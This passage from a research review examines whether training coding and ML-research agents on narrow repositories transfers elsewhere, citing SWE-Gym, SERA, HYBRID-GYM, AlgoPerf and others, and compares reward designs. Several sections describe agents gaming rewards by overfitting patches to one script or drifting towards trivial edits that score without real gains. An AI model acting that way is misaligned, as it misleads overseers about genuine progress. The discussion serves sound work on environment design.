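Yang and colleagues describe the loss on other repositories as slight, showing it in a chart but giving no number in their discussion. Other results suggest that the SymPy specialist was still much better on unfamiliar code than before training. The same model solved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 507 attempts at similar bugs from many repositories. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 1.8% without any training, though with a different harness.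 A slight drop from 8.6% would leave the specialist well above 1.8%. If so, training improved its results on unseen code as well, and the agent isn't overfitted.

### Adding repositories

With the amount of training held constant, drawing it from more repositories improved performance on unseen code. Yang and colleagues trained models on about 700 attempts drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and performance on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories. On such a curve, going from 4 repositories to 8 helps about as much as going from 50 to 100.

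Pan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the diversity of repositories was "not yet a bottleneck" and that collecting more attempts at tasks would help more. They used SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 real issues from 11 repositories, and trained models on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the training with a half or a quarter of the data, removing attempts at random in one version and adding whole repositories in alphabetical order in another. With a quarter of the data, training on complete repositories worked better than training on a random selection of distinct tasks.

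The two results are compatible. If performance grows logarithmically with the number of repositories, going from 4 to 11 brings less than a third of the gain of going from 4 to 100. Pan and colleagues' scores are each uncertain by about 2 points, which could easily hide a gain that small. Their experiment also stopped at 11 repositories, and they list limited diversity among SWE-Gym's weaknesses.

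Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*. They applied one training procedure to three collections of tasks, using a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that Si and colleagues had trained. The model solved 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, 54.8% after training on SWE-Gym's 11 repositories, and 54.6% after training on SWE-smith's 128. A new collection from 5,200 repositories brought it to 64.0%. The effect of repository count is unclear, because the new collection also has the most tasks, and SWE-smith's bugs are artificial while the other two collections use real code changes. The clearest finding is that 11 repositories were enough for a very large improvement on projects outside the training set.

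### Specialising in Django

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training on a repository helps with later work in it. The researchers wanted a cheap way to adapt an agent to a company's private code. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, receives a vague request to fix something near a randomly chosen function. It makes a change, describes it, and then tries to reproduce it from the description. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, learns by imitating these attempts. Django, a web framework, accounts for 231 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, so the Django test set is ten times as large as the SymPy test set in Yang and colleagues' study.

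Shen and colleagues varied the share of training examples that came from Django between 0, 25, 75 and 100%. Results on Django improved as the share increased. With only Django examples, the model matched its teacher's score of 51.2% after about 8,000 examples, while the model trained without Django had not reached that score after 16,000. At 1,500 examples, both the 75% and the 100% mixtures did significantly better than the one without Django. The researchers report no significant difference between 75% and 100%, so a developer could perhaps include some non-Django data with little loss of performance on Django.

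They also trained a SymPy specialist and tried filtering the training examples in different ways. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

| Training data | Django (231 issues) | SymPy (75 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| That repository, unfiltered | 49.9 | 46.7 |
| That repository, long edits removed | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| That repository, long edits and long tool outputs removed | 50.1 | 44.9 |
| Half Django, half SymPy | 50.1 | 46.2 |
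| 121 other repositories | 45.6 | 48.9 |
| None (the teacher model) | 51.2 | 48.9 |

Every model trained on Django beat the general model on Django by at least 4 points. Of the three models trained on SymPy alone, only the one trained without long edits beat the general model, by fewer than two issues. For their main results, Shen and colleagues chose the best filter for each repository using the same issues that supply the final scores. On SymPy, this choice could account for the whole advantage.

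Some of the Django gain may also come from training on corrected code. Shen and colleagues didn't use the test issues to create their training tasks, but they took the code from five dates spread across the period those issues cover. A later version of Django would already contain the fixes for earlier issues. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of SymPy that predates all their test issues.

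Shen and colleagues say the specialist succeeds because it stores knowledge of the repository in its weights, while the teacher has to read the code. The specialist resembles the policy that does well without reading a familiar script, except that here the knowledge is useful because the user wants help with that same repository. Stored knowledge may matter less when an agent can read more. The scores in the table come from agents that could take in about 32,000 tokens at once. With twice that limit, the teacher's score on SymPy rose to 56.0%, while the specialist's fell to 48.0%. On Django both improved, but the teacher moved ahead, 58.6% against 56.6%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the specialists having trained only on shorter attempts.

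They do not report how the specialists performed on other repositories, so their experiment measures the benefit of specialisation but not its cost.

### Which training tasks transfer

Training can be narrow in its type of task as well as in its code. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on four simple exercises, such as finding a function from a description and adding a comment to it. None of them involves resolving an issue. The paper compared the results with those from training on existing issue-fixing collections, including R2E-Gym, which covers 10 repositories. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model solved.

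| Training data | Repositories | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 11 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 10 | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 128 | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 762 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

Training on SWE-Gym almost tripled the model's success at fixing issues but cut its success at writing tests by more than two thirds. Training on SWE-smith did not cause this drop. Its greater number of repositories may have helped, but it also had ten times as many training examples as SWE-Gym and a different teacher. Similarly, training a research agent on many language-model scripts could still make it worse at some other kind of research problem.

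Xie and colleagues also tested what makes an exercise useful. Most of the benefit for issue fixing disappeared when the agent had to find a function but only describe its plan in a message instead of editing a file. Programming puzzles confined to a single file also transferred poorly. The useful skills therefore seem to be searching a large project and editing it reliably.

In another comparison, they used 500 function-finding examples each time and varied only the repositories they came from. Examples from 500 repositories worked better than examples from 7. Examples from the 12 SWE-bench repositories gave the agent no advantage on SWE-bench, which seems to contradict the results for SymPy and Django. However, the agent saw only about 42 examples per repository, compared with 700 for Yang and colleagues' specialist and 8,000 for Shen and colleagues'. Finding functions may also teach an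 agent less about a project than repairing it does. And the test used only 50 easy issues, which an agent may be able to solve without knowing the project well.

### Why narrow training still helped elsewhere

Training on SWE-Gym's 11 repositories helped agents a great deal on the 12 in SWE-bench, and the SymPy specialist apparently lost only a little performance on other projects. These results partly count against the worry that a research agent trained on a few codebases would mostly learn their quirks.

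A likely reason is that untrained models fail in basic ways that any repository can help correct. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating an action in 29.4% of its attempts. Xie and colleagues' training reduced this to under 2%. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between models trained on attempts that had reproduced the intended change exactly and models trained on attempts that nobody had checked. The models were presumably learning how to work through a codebase more than how to write particular fixes.

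Si and colleagues' agent probably learned something similar as fewer of its patches crashed. But the concern about overfitting is about what a research agent learns once it can write code that runs.

### Differences from research agents

All the specialists learned by imitation. Claude and GLM-4.5-Air read the code before editing it, so a model that copies them learns to do the same. Reinforcement learning can instead favour an agent that skips the reading if its patches score well.

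The experiment closest to reinforcement learning had mixed results. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on its own successful attempts and its teachers', its score on an easier set of 300 issues fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They also trained two models for two rounds on their own successes, using a harness that guides the agent through fixed steps. The smaller model's score rose from 7% to 10%, but the larger model's barely changed. The successes came disproportionately from easy tasks, so Pan and colleagues limited how many attempts they kept for each task. Si and colleagues' agent faced a similar pull towards easy edits.

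A single repository also contains many problems. Yang and colleagues' 700 SymPy attempts covered hundreds of different bugs, and no single edit could fix them all, so the agent had to investigate each one. Si and colleagues' agent could earn a reward with the same two edits at every step, which is like training a software agent on one bug over and over.

Patches also have to meet different standards in software engineering and in research. A fix for SymPy only has to work in SymPy, and the agent earns no further reward once the tests pass. Work on a training script has no such stopping point, and an improvement is mainly interesting as research if it also works elsewhere. The software results therefore help predict whether an agent will overfit, but they give no estimate of how often its patches will do so.

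An agent trained on many repositories can still overfit to whatever else stays the same during training. Shen and colleagues trained their general model on 121 repositories, but always with the same tools. When they used it through Claude Code, it sometimes tried to call a submit tool that doesn't exist there, and even small differences in formatting made its work noticeably worse. A research agent trained on many scripts, but always with the same five-minute limit on the same GPU, could similarly overfit to those conditions.

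## Changing the environment: several references, varied starting code and held-out families

To help agents learn more than the quirks of one script, designers can test each patch in several programs, vary the code that agents start from, or keep whole families of tasks out of training. These remedies address different faults, and some versions of them do not fix the original problem.

### References that only set the scale

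Many environments already compare an agent with hundreds of reference solutions. *MLE-bench* (2024) gives each submission the medal it would have won on the Kaggle competition's leaderboard. It uses the private leaderboard because some Kaggle entries had overfitted to the public one. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) turns the agent's rank into a reward:

*reward = 1 − p/N*

where p is the agent's position among N entries. An agent in 50th place out of 1,000 earns 0.95. The final reward is the average for the public and private leaderboards.

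On any one leaderboard, a patch with a higher score ranks at least as high as one with a lower score, regardless of the other entries. The human entries therefore affect how much reward an improvement earns, but comparing a patch with them doesn't show whether it would fail in someone else's program.

Leaderboards can concentrate the reward on gains that are unlikely to transfer. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A submission that scores 0.99996 beats only 87.7% of entries and wins no medal, while a perfect score wins gold. Under MLE-Dojo's formula, the last 0.00004 could add about an eighth of the scale to an agent's reward, and an agent that pursued it would probably be fitting a few odd cases in one test set. Medals also hide progress on hard tasks. Of the 17 tasks in *MLE-World*'s comparison, 12 produced no gold medals, and one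 produced more than half of all the gold medals.

### References as further test beds

The same reference solutions would be more useful if the environment tested the agent's patch in each of them. For example, if a competition has five good public programs, the agent could edit one, and the environment would make the same change in the other four and measure the gain in each. A patch that overfits by only fixing a bug in the first program would gain nothing in the others, so its overall score would fall.

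AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, is a well-developed example, although its entrants were human teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses its first competition. Each entry had to train eight models, for jobs such as translation, speech recognition and reconstructing MRI scans, and its score depended on how quickly each model reached a set target. No entry reached the target on all eight. The winner of the main contest, an optimiser called Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight models, so a competition on any one of the other six alone would have picked a different winner.

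An agent that earns its reward on several test beds can eventually overfit to that set, so the designer should reserve one or two for the final test. Running the extra tests only at the end, as the researchers did with Arbor's search harness, takes less compute and detects overfitted patches, but it doesn't discourage the agent from writing them.

### Mean gain, worst gain or share improved

Once a patch has several scores, the designer has to combine them into one reward. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage by which three patches cut training time in four codebases.

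| Patch | Codebase 1 | Codebase 2 | Codebase 3 | Codebase 4 | Mean gain | Worst gain | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2.0 | −2 | 25% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1.0 | −4 | 75% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 50% |

Rewarding the mean gain favours patch A, even though it slows down three of the four codebases. The mean is a good guide to how a patch will do on other codebases if gains are normally distributed, but a serious bug in one reference implementation can produce a gain that outweighs several losses. Capping each gain at 4 points would cut A's mean to 0 and leave the means of the other two patches unchanged, so B would score highest.

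The share of implementations improved is higher for B but does not reflect the size of B's loss in the fourth codebase. It is also noisy, because a patch with no effect will appear to improve about half of the codebases by chance. An improvement should therefore count only if it exceeds the usual difference between repeated runs.

Ranking patches by their worst gain favours C. This rule is attractive if users can't tell which of the test codebases their own code resembles. But a patch that only rewords a comment also has a worst gain of 0, so it ties with C and beats A and B. Si and colleagues' agent already drifted towards simple edits, and this rule would probably encourage that. If one codebase already contained an improvement, that improvement's worst gain would also stay near zero, however much it helped elsewhere.

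AlgoPerf's score reflects both how many models an entry trains to the target and how fast it does so. It measures the share of models on which the entry reaches the target within a given multiple of the fastest time, such as 1.5, and averages that share over a range of multiples. Kasimbeg and colleagues show why this matters with an entry called CASPR Adaptive, which ranked third by average speed-up but earned a valid time on only four of the eight models. The average penalized these misses only lightly because it counted each one as if the entry had reached the target just as time ran out.

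The mean of capped gains looks like the most sensible choice for training an agent, because it still rewards larger improvements and no single codebase can dominate it. The other two measures would be useful for checking the winning patches.

### The porting problem

All of these rules assume the same patch has run in every codebase. But a patch changes specific lines of one program, so somebody has to rewrite it for each of the other codebases. If the rewrite contains a mistake, a good idea gets a bad score.

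Suppose that each port works 80% of the time and a faulty one gains nothing. On average, this reduces a good patch's mean gain in the other codebases by a fifth. But the patch's worst gain falls to zero if even one port is faulty, and the chance of that is 59% with four ports and 97% with 16. A designer who rewards the worst gain would therefore reject most good patches because of porting mistakes.

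Even specialists find it hard to make two versions of the same method behave alike. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested 13 entries on nine models, with one fixed configuration per entry. The winner was a version of the optimiser Schedule-Free AdamW written in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. An equivalent version in JAX, another framework, reached the target on a different set of models. They believe the cause was differences in running speed between the frameworks. Someone who saw results from only one version would have misjudged which models the optimiser works on.

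In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, agents that receive a description of the changes behind the next nanoGPT record do something close to porting, because they have to turn a known idea into working code. Zhao and colleagues found that no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average without hints. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with pseudocode, a written description and a short paper-style summary together, but recovered only 46%.

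They then had o3-mini build on its own code instead of the human scripts. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up and none of the third. It recovered only about 20% of the second, compared with 60% when it started from the human version of that script. For this second step, o3-mini had all three types of hint when it built on its own code, but only the written description when it started from the human script. It generally did better with all three than with the description alone, so the drop probably came from the surrounding code. These models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably port changes more reliably.

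One solution is to make every codebase call the patch in the same way. AlgoPerf entrants write a few functions, such as one that updates the model's weights and one that selects training data, and each model's training program calls those functions. This makes most porting within a framework unnecessary, but also rules out many kinds of patch, including changes to the model's architecture. DiscoGen, a task generator from Goldie and colleagues, similarly divides its programs into modules with fixed inputs and outputs. They found that agents' code often failed anyway because it was too closely tied to the training datasets, for example by hard-coding the dimensions of the data.

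If a patch doesn't fit a common interface, the agent could port it within a fixed time limit. The designer could record crashes separately from patches that run but make the result worse. It would also help to have the agent port a control the same way, using a change already known to help in every codebase. If the control fails, the porting is probably at fault.

### Ways to vary the starting code

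Additional test beds check the patch, but an agent that always starts from the same file can still learn to propose edits without reading that file. Varying the starting code is meant to prevent this, and how well it works depends on what changes in the code.

The easiest method is to rewrite the code without changing its behaviour, by renaming variables, reordering functions or splitting a file in two. The designer can check that the behaviour is unchanged by running both versions with the same random seed and comparing the losses. Rewriting the code stops the agent from recognising a script by its text. But each patch still improves the score by the same amount, so an agent that doubles the learning rate whatever the script contains still gets its full reward.

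Changing the settings between copies stops that agent from relying on the same change every time. If the learning rate is too low in some copies, about right in others and too high in the rest, doubling it helps in some and hurts in others, so the agent has to find out which kind of copy it has. Each copy needs its own baseline run but no new code. The main risk is that the agent becomes good at tuning a short list of settings and learns little else.

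A designer can also plant weaknesses, as Yang and colleagues did when they added bugs to working software. For a training script, this might mean removing warm-up or deleting a scaling factor from the attention mechanism. The original script then serves as a reference solution, so nobody has to write one. An agent trained this way may learn to restore the textbook version of any script it is given, which is useful but different from improving sound code. Including some copies with no planted weakness would discourage unnecessary repairs.

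Rewriting the program in another framework takes more work, but it exposes patches that depend on one framework's defaults. In the first AlgoPerf competition, Kasimbeg and colleagues found that PyTorch and JAX give a standard layer different starting weights and use different versions of a common activation function. Without newer PyTorch features, the speed gap between the frameworks could reach 60%. Engineering work brought most differences to within 12%, but a 12% gap is still larger than the 8% speed-up of the winner in the contest for optimisers that need no tuning. The designer should therefore measure a patch's gain against a baseline in the same framework.

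### Small variations on a familiar program

AlgoPerf also tested entries on altered versions of its own models, such as one with a different activation function. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) explains that the organisers draw these variants at random only after entrants have frozen their code, to deter entries that work only on the standard models. An entry that fails on a variant also loses its score on the original model.

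In the main contest, this rule voided only 7 of the 88 scores on the original models. Five of those were on a single model, where CASPR Adaptive trained the variant so quickly that other entries exceeded the limit of four times the fastest result. Ignoring the variants would have changed the leaderboard little, apart from swapping two entries. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing the six variants with one or two new models, which they expect to provide similar benefits at lower cost.

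The variants may still have helped, because entrants knew about them and could prepare. But the result suggests that a slightly altered program is often a poor substitute for a different one.

### Nineteen tasks from one lineage

The speedrunning benchmark is an example of varied starting code that people produced naturally. Its tasks come from 19 of the 20 steps between 21 successive records. It leaves out the other step because that speed-up came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch. The starting scripts differ greatly in speed, and each has a human improvement as its reference solution. Once a script contains Muon, proposing Muon earns nothing, so an agent can't rely on the same edit every time.

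However, each script descends from the one before it, so a quirk in the first may survive in all the others. They also all train a version of GPT-2 on the same dataset, to the same target loss and on the same type of hardware. In the earlier statistical model, a patch tested on one codebase keeps 20% of its gain on other codebases. If codebase-specific gains had a correlation of 0.8 across these scripts, testing on all 19 would raise that share to only 24%.

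The shared history also leaks answers, because an agent that trains on a later script has already seen many of the improvements that earlier tasks require. A random split into training and test tasks would therefore overstate what the agent had learned, and it would be better to train on earlier steps and test on later ones. Zhao and colleagues found that later records tend to be harder to reproduce, so the test should compare the agent with its untrained version on the same later steps. Even then, the result would only show whether the agent can keep improving nanoGPT scripts.

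### Leaving out a task family

A leave-one-family-out test checks whether training helps with a different type of research problem. Suppose a designer has tasks in five families, such as optimiser design and image classification. They train the agent on four families and test it on the fifth. They then go back to the original model and repeat the process until each family has been the test family once. The result is

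*transfer gain = average over families of (score after training on the other families − score before training)*

where both scores come from the family that the training left out.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) defines this test formally for planning problems, with training on eight domains and testing on a ninth. *LatentGym* (2026) applies it to four small environments, including hangman and word ladders. The researchers train an eight-billion-parameter model on three of them, then run the trained and untrained versions on the fourth. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes a harsher version for cases with few environments, in which the agent trains on one and is tested on all the others. This is closer to training an agent on a single reference implementation.

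Lin and colleagues ran one round of such a test on research tasks by leaving out the Qwen3 family. A complete test would repeat this for each of their other seven families.

The result of a test on held-out families depends heavily on what counts as a family. If nanoGPT and nanochat count as different families, an agent can train on one and be tested on the other, even though they are closely related. *ADIAS* (2026) optimised an agent's harness on a single type of chore in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. The agent then succeeded in 94.0% of 134 test cases covering several types of chore, compared with 78.4% for the next best method. This suggests that an agent doesn't always need to train on many families. But the high score may partly reflect how similar the chores are. They all take place in the same kind of simulated household, so a new chore is more like a new dataset than an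 unfamiliar codebase.

### Testing on a family and training on it

Keeping a family out of training lets developers measure transfer, but it doesn't improve transfer and it makes the training less varied. After measuring transfer, developers may do better to train the final agent on every family, as Goldie and colleagues recommend for DiscoGen. The measurement then applies to the training method rather than the final agent, which has no unseen family left. To test the final agent, developers would have to keep one family out permanently.

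Any improvement has to come from the variety of the tasks the agent does train on. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured this for agents that work through a command line. They sorted about 3,500 tasks into eight domains, trained agents by reinforcement learning on some or all of the domains, and tested them on about 300 other tasks from all eight. The model solved 32.3% of the test tasks before this training, 49.2% after training on two domains, 53.6% after four, 55.2% after six and 53.9% after all eight.

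Scores on 300 tasks vary by about 3 points by chance, so the first three results are indistinguishable. Training on just debugging and systems tasks produced almost 80% of the gain from training on all eight domains. The agent trained on these two domains improved by 8.7 points on debugging, 18.5 points on data tasks and 25.0 points on security tasks, although it had not trained on data or security. It trained on only about 800 tasks, so the drop in performance from four domains to two might be due to fewer tasks rather than less variety.

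Yao and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly improves general habits, such as avoiding repetition, and that the model already has most of the specific skills. If so, a few families might be enough to teach a research agent how to work. It is less clear that they would teach it which changes to a training script are likely to help, since a command-line task ends when the agent passes its checks. Some evidence suggests that variety in research tasks helps. Goldie and colleagues found that instructions tuned on 30 DiscoGen tasks scored higher on held-out domains than instructions tuned on one task, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

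### What variety costs

Scoring every entry in the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, or nearly 394,000 GPU-hours. Few research groups have enough computing power to do that repeatedly while training an agent.

A fixed budget of runs can often produce more transferred gain when it covers several codebases. Si and colleagues tested 128 ideas at each step on one script, but they could have tested 16 ideas on each of eight scripts. If the scripts took equally long to run, the only extra computing would be a baseline run for each. However, GRPO would then compare each idea with 15 others instead of 127, which would make the advantages noisier.

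Designers can also test every patch in one codebase and only the best few in the others. This can catch overfitted patches with little compute, although the agent would still learn mostly from the first codebase. Another way to save compute is to repeat each run fewer times. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend three repetitions instead of five, which would cut AlgoPerf's compute by 40%.

Writing the environments also takes a lot of work, and language models can now do much of it. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 generate research tasks from 1,000 topics. They dropped 86 topics for lack of a suitable dataset and 359 because repeated debugging didn't produce a working environment. The remaining 555 needed no human work, but a task passed if its code ran from start to finish and returned a valid number, even if that number didn't measure anything worthwhile.

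Generated tasks often have such faults. Yao and colleagues ran an automated review of TMax, a collection of about 15,000 generated command-line environments, and found problems such as weak checks or mismatched instructions in more than 60% of them. They then trained models of several sizes on a filtered set less than 30% as large. The average gain from training was more than twice as large as with the full set on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. The filter also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, so part of the benefit may come from dropping overly hard tasks. Still, a designer would probably do better to fix the scoring of existing environments before generating thousands more.

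### Shallow variants

Counting tasks can greatly exaggerate their variety. DiscoGen can generate almost 100 billion tasks in 14 domains, but about 98% of them belong to a single domain, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The totals are large because each task combines a choice of modules to edit with a choice of datasets. Adding one dataset to a domain nearly triples its number of tasks, even though the algorithms in the codebase stay the same. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing a domain with equal probability, then choosing a task within it.

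DiscoGen's tasks do differ from one another, however. When Goldie and colleagues ranked agents on each task in a smaller test set, the average correlation between the rankings was about 0.4, low enough that different tasks may often favour different agents. The estimate is rough because they compared only a few models.

A designer can check for shallow variants by running the same batch of patches on two variants. If each patch's gain is nearly the same on both, the second variant adds little more than a repeat run on the first would. If the gains differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same patch, the second variant can help separate general gains from codebase-specific ones.

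### When a developer wants a specialist

Some developers have good reason not to care about transfer. If a company trains all its models in one codebase, a reward that penalised codebase-specific gains would discourage useful improvements.

Even a specialist agent has to cope with change. The company will fix bugs, replace its optimiser and buy new hardware, and a patch that depended on the old code may stop working. The company could train its agent on older versions of the codebase and test it on the newest one, without using unrelated projects. The company would need a wider test only if it wanted to use the agent on other code or present its results as evidence of general research ability.
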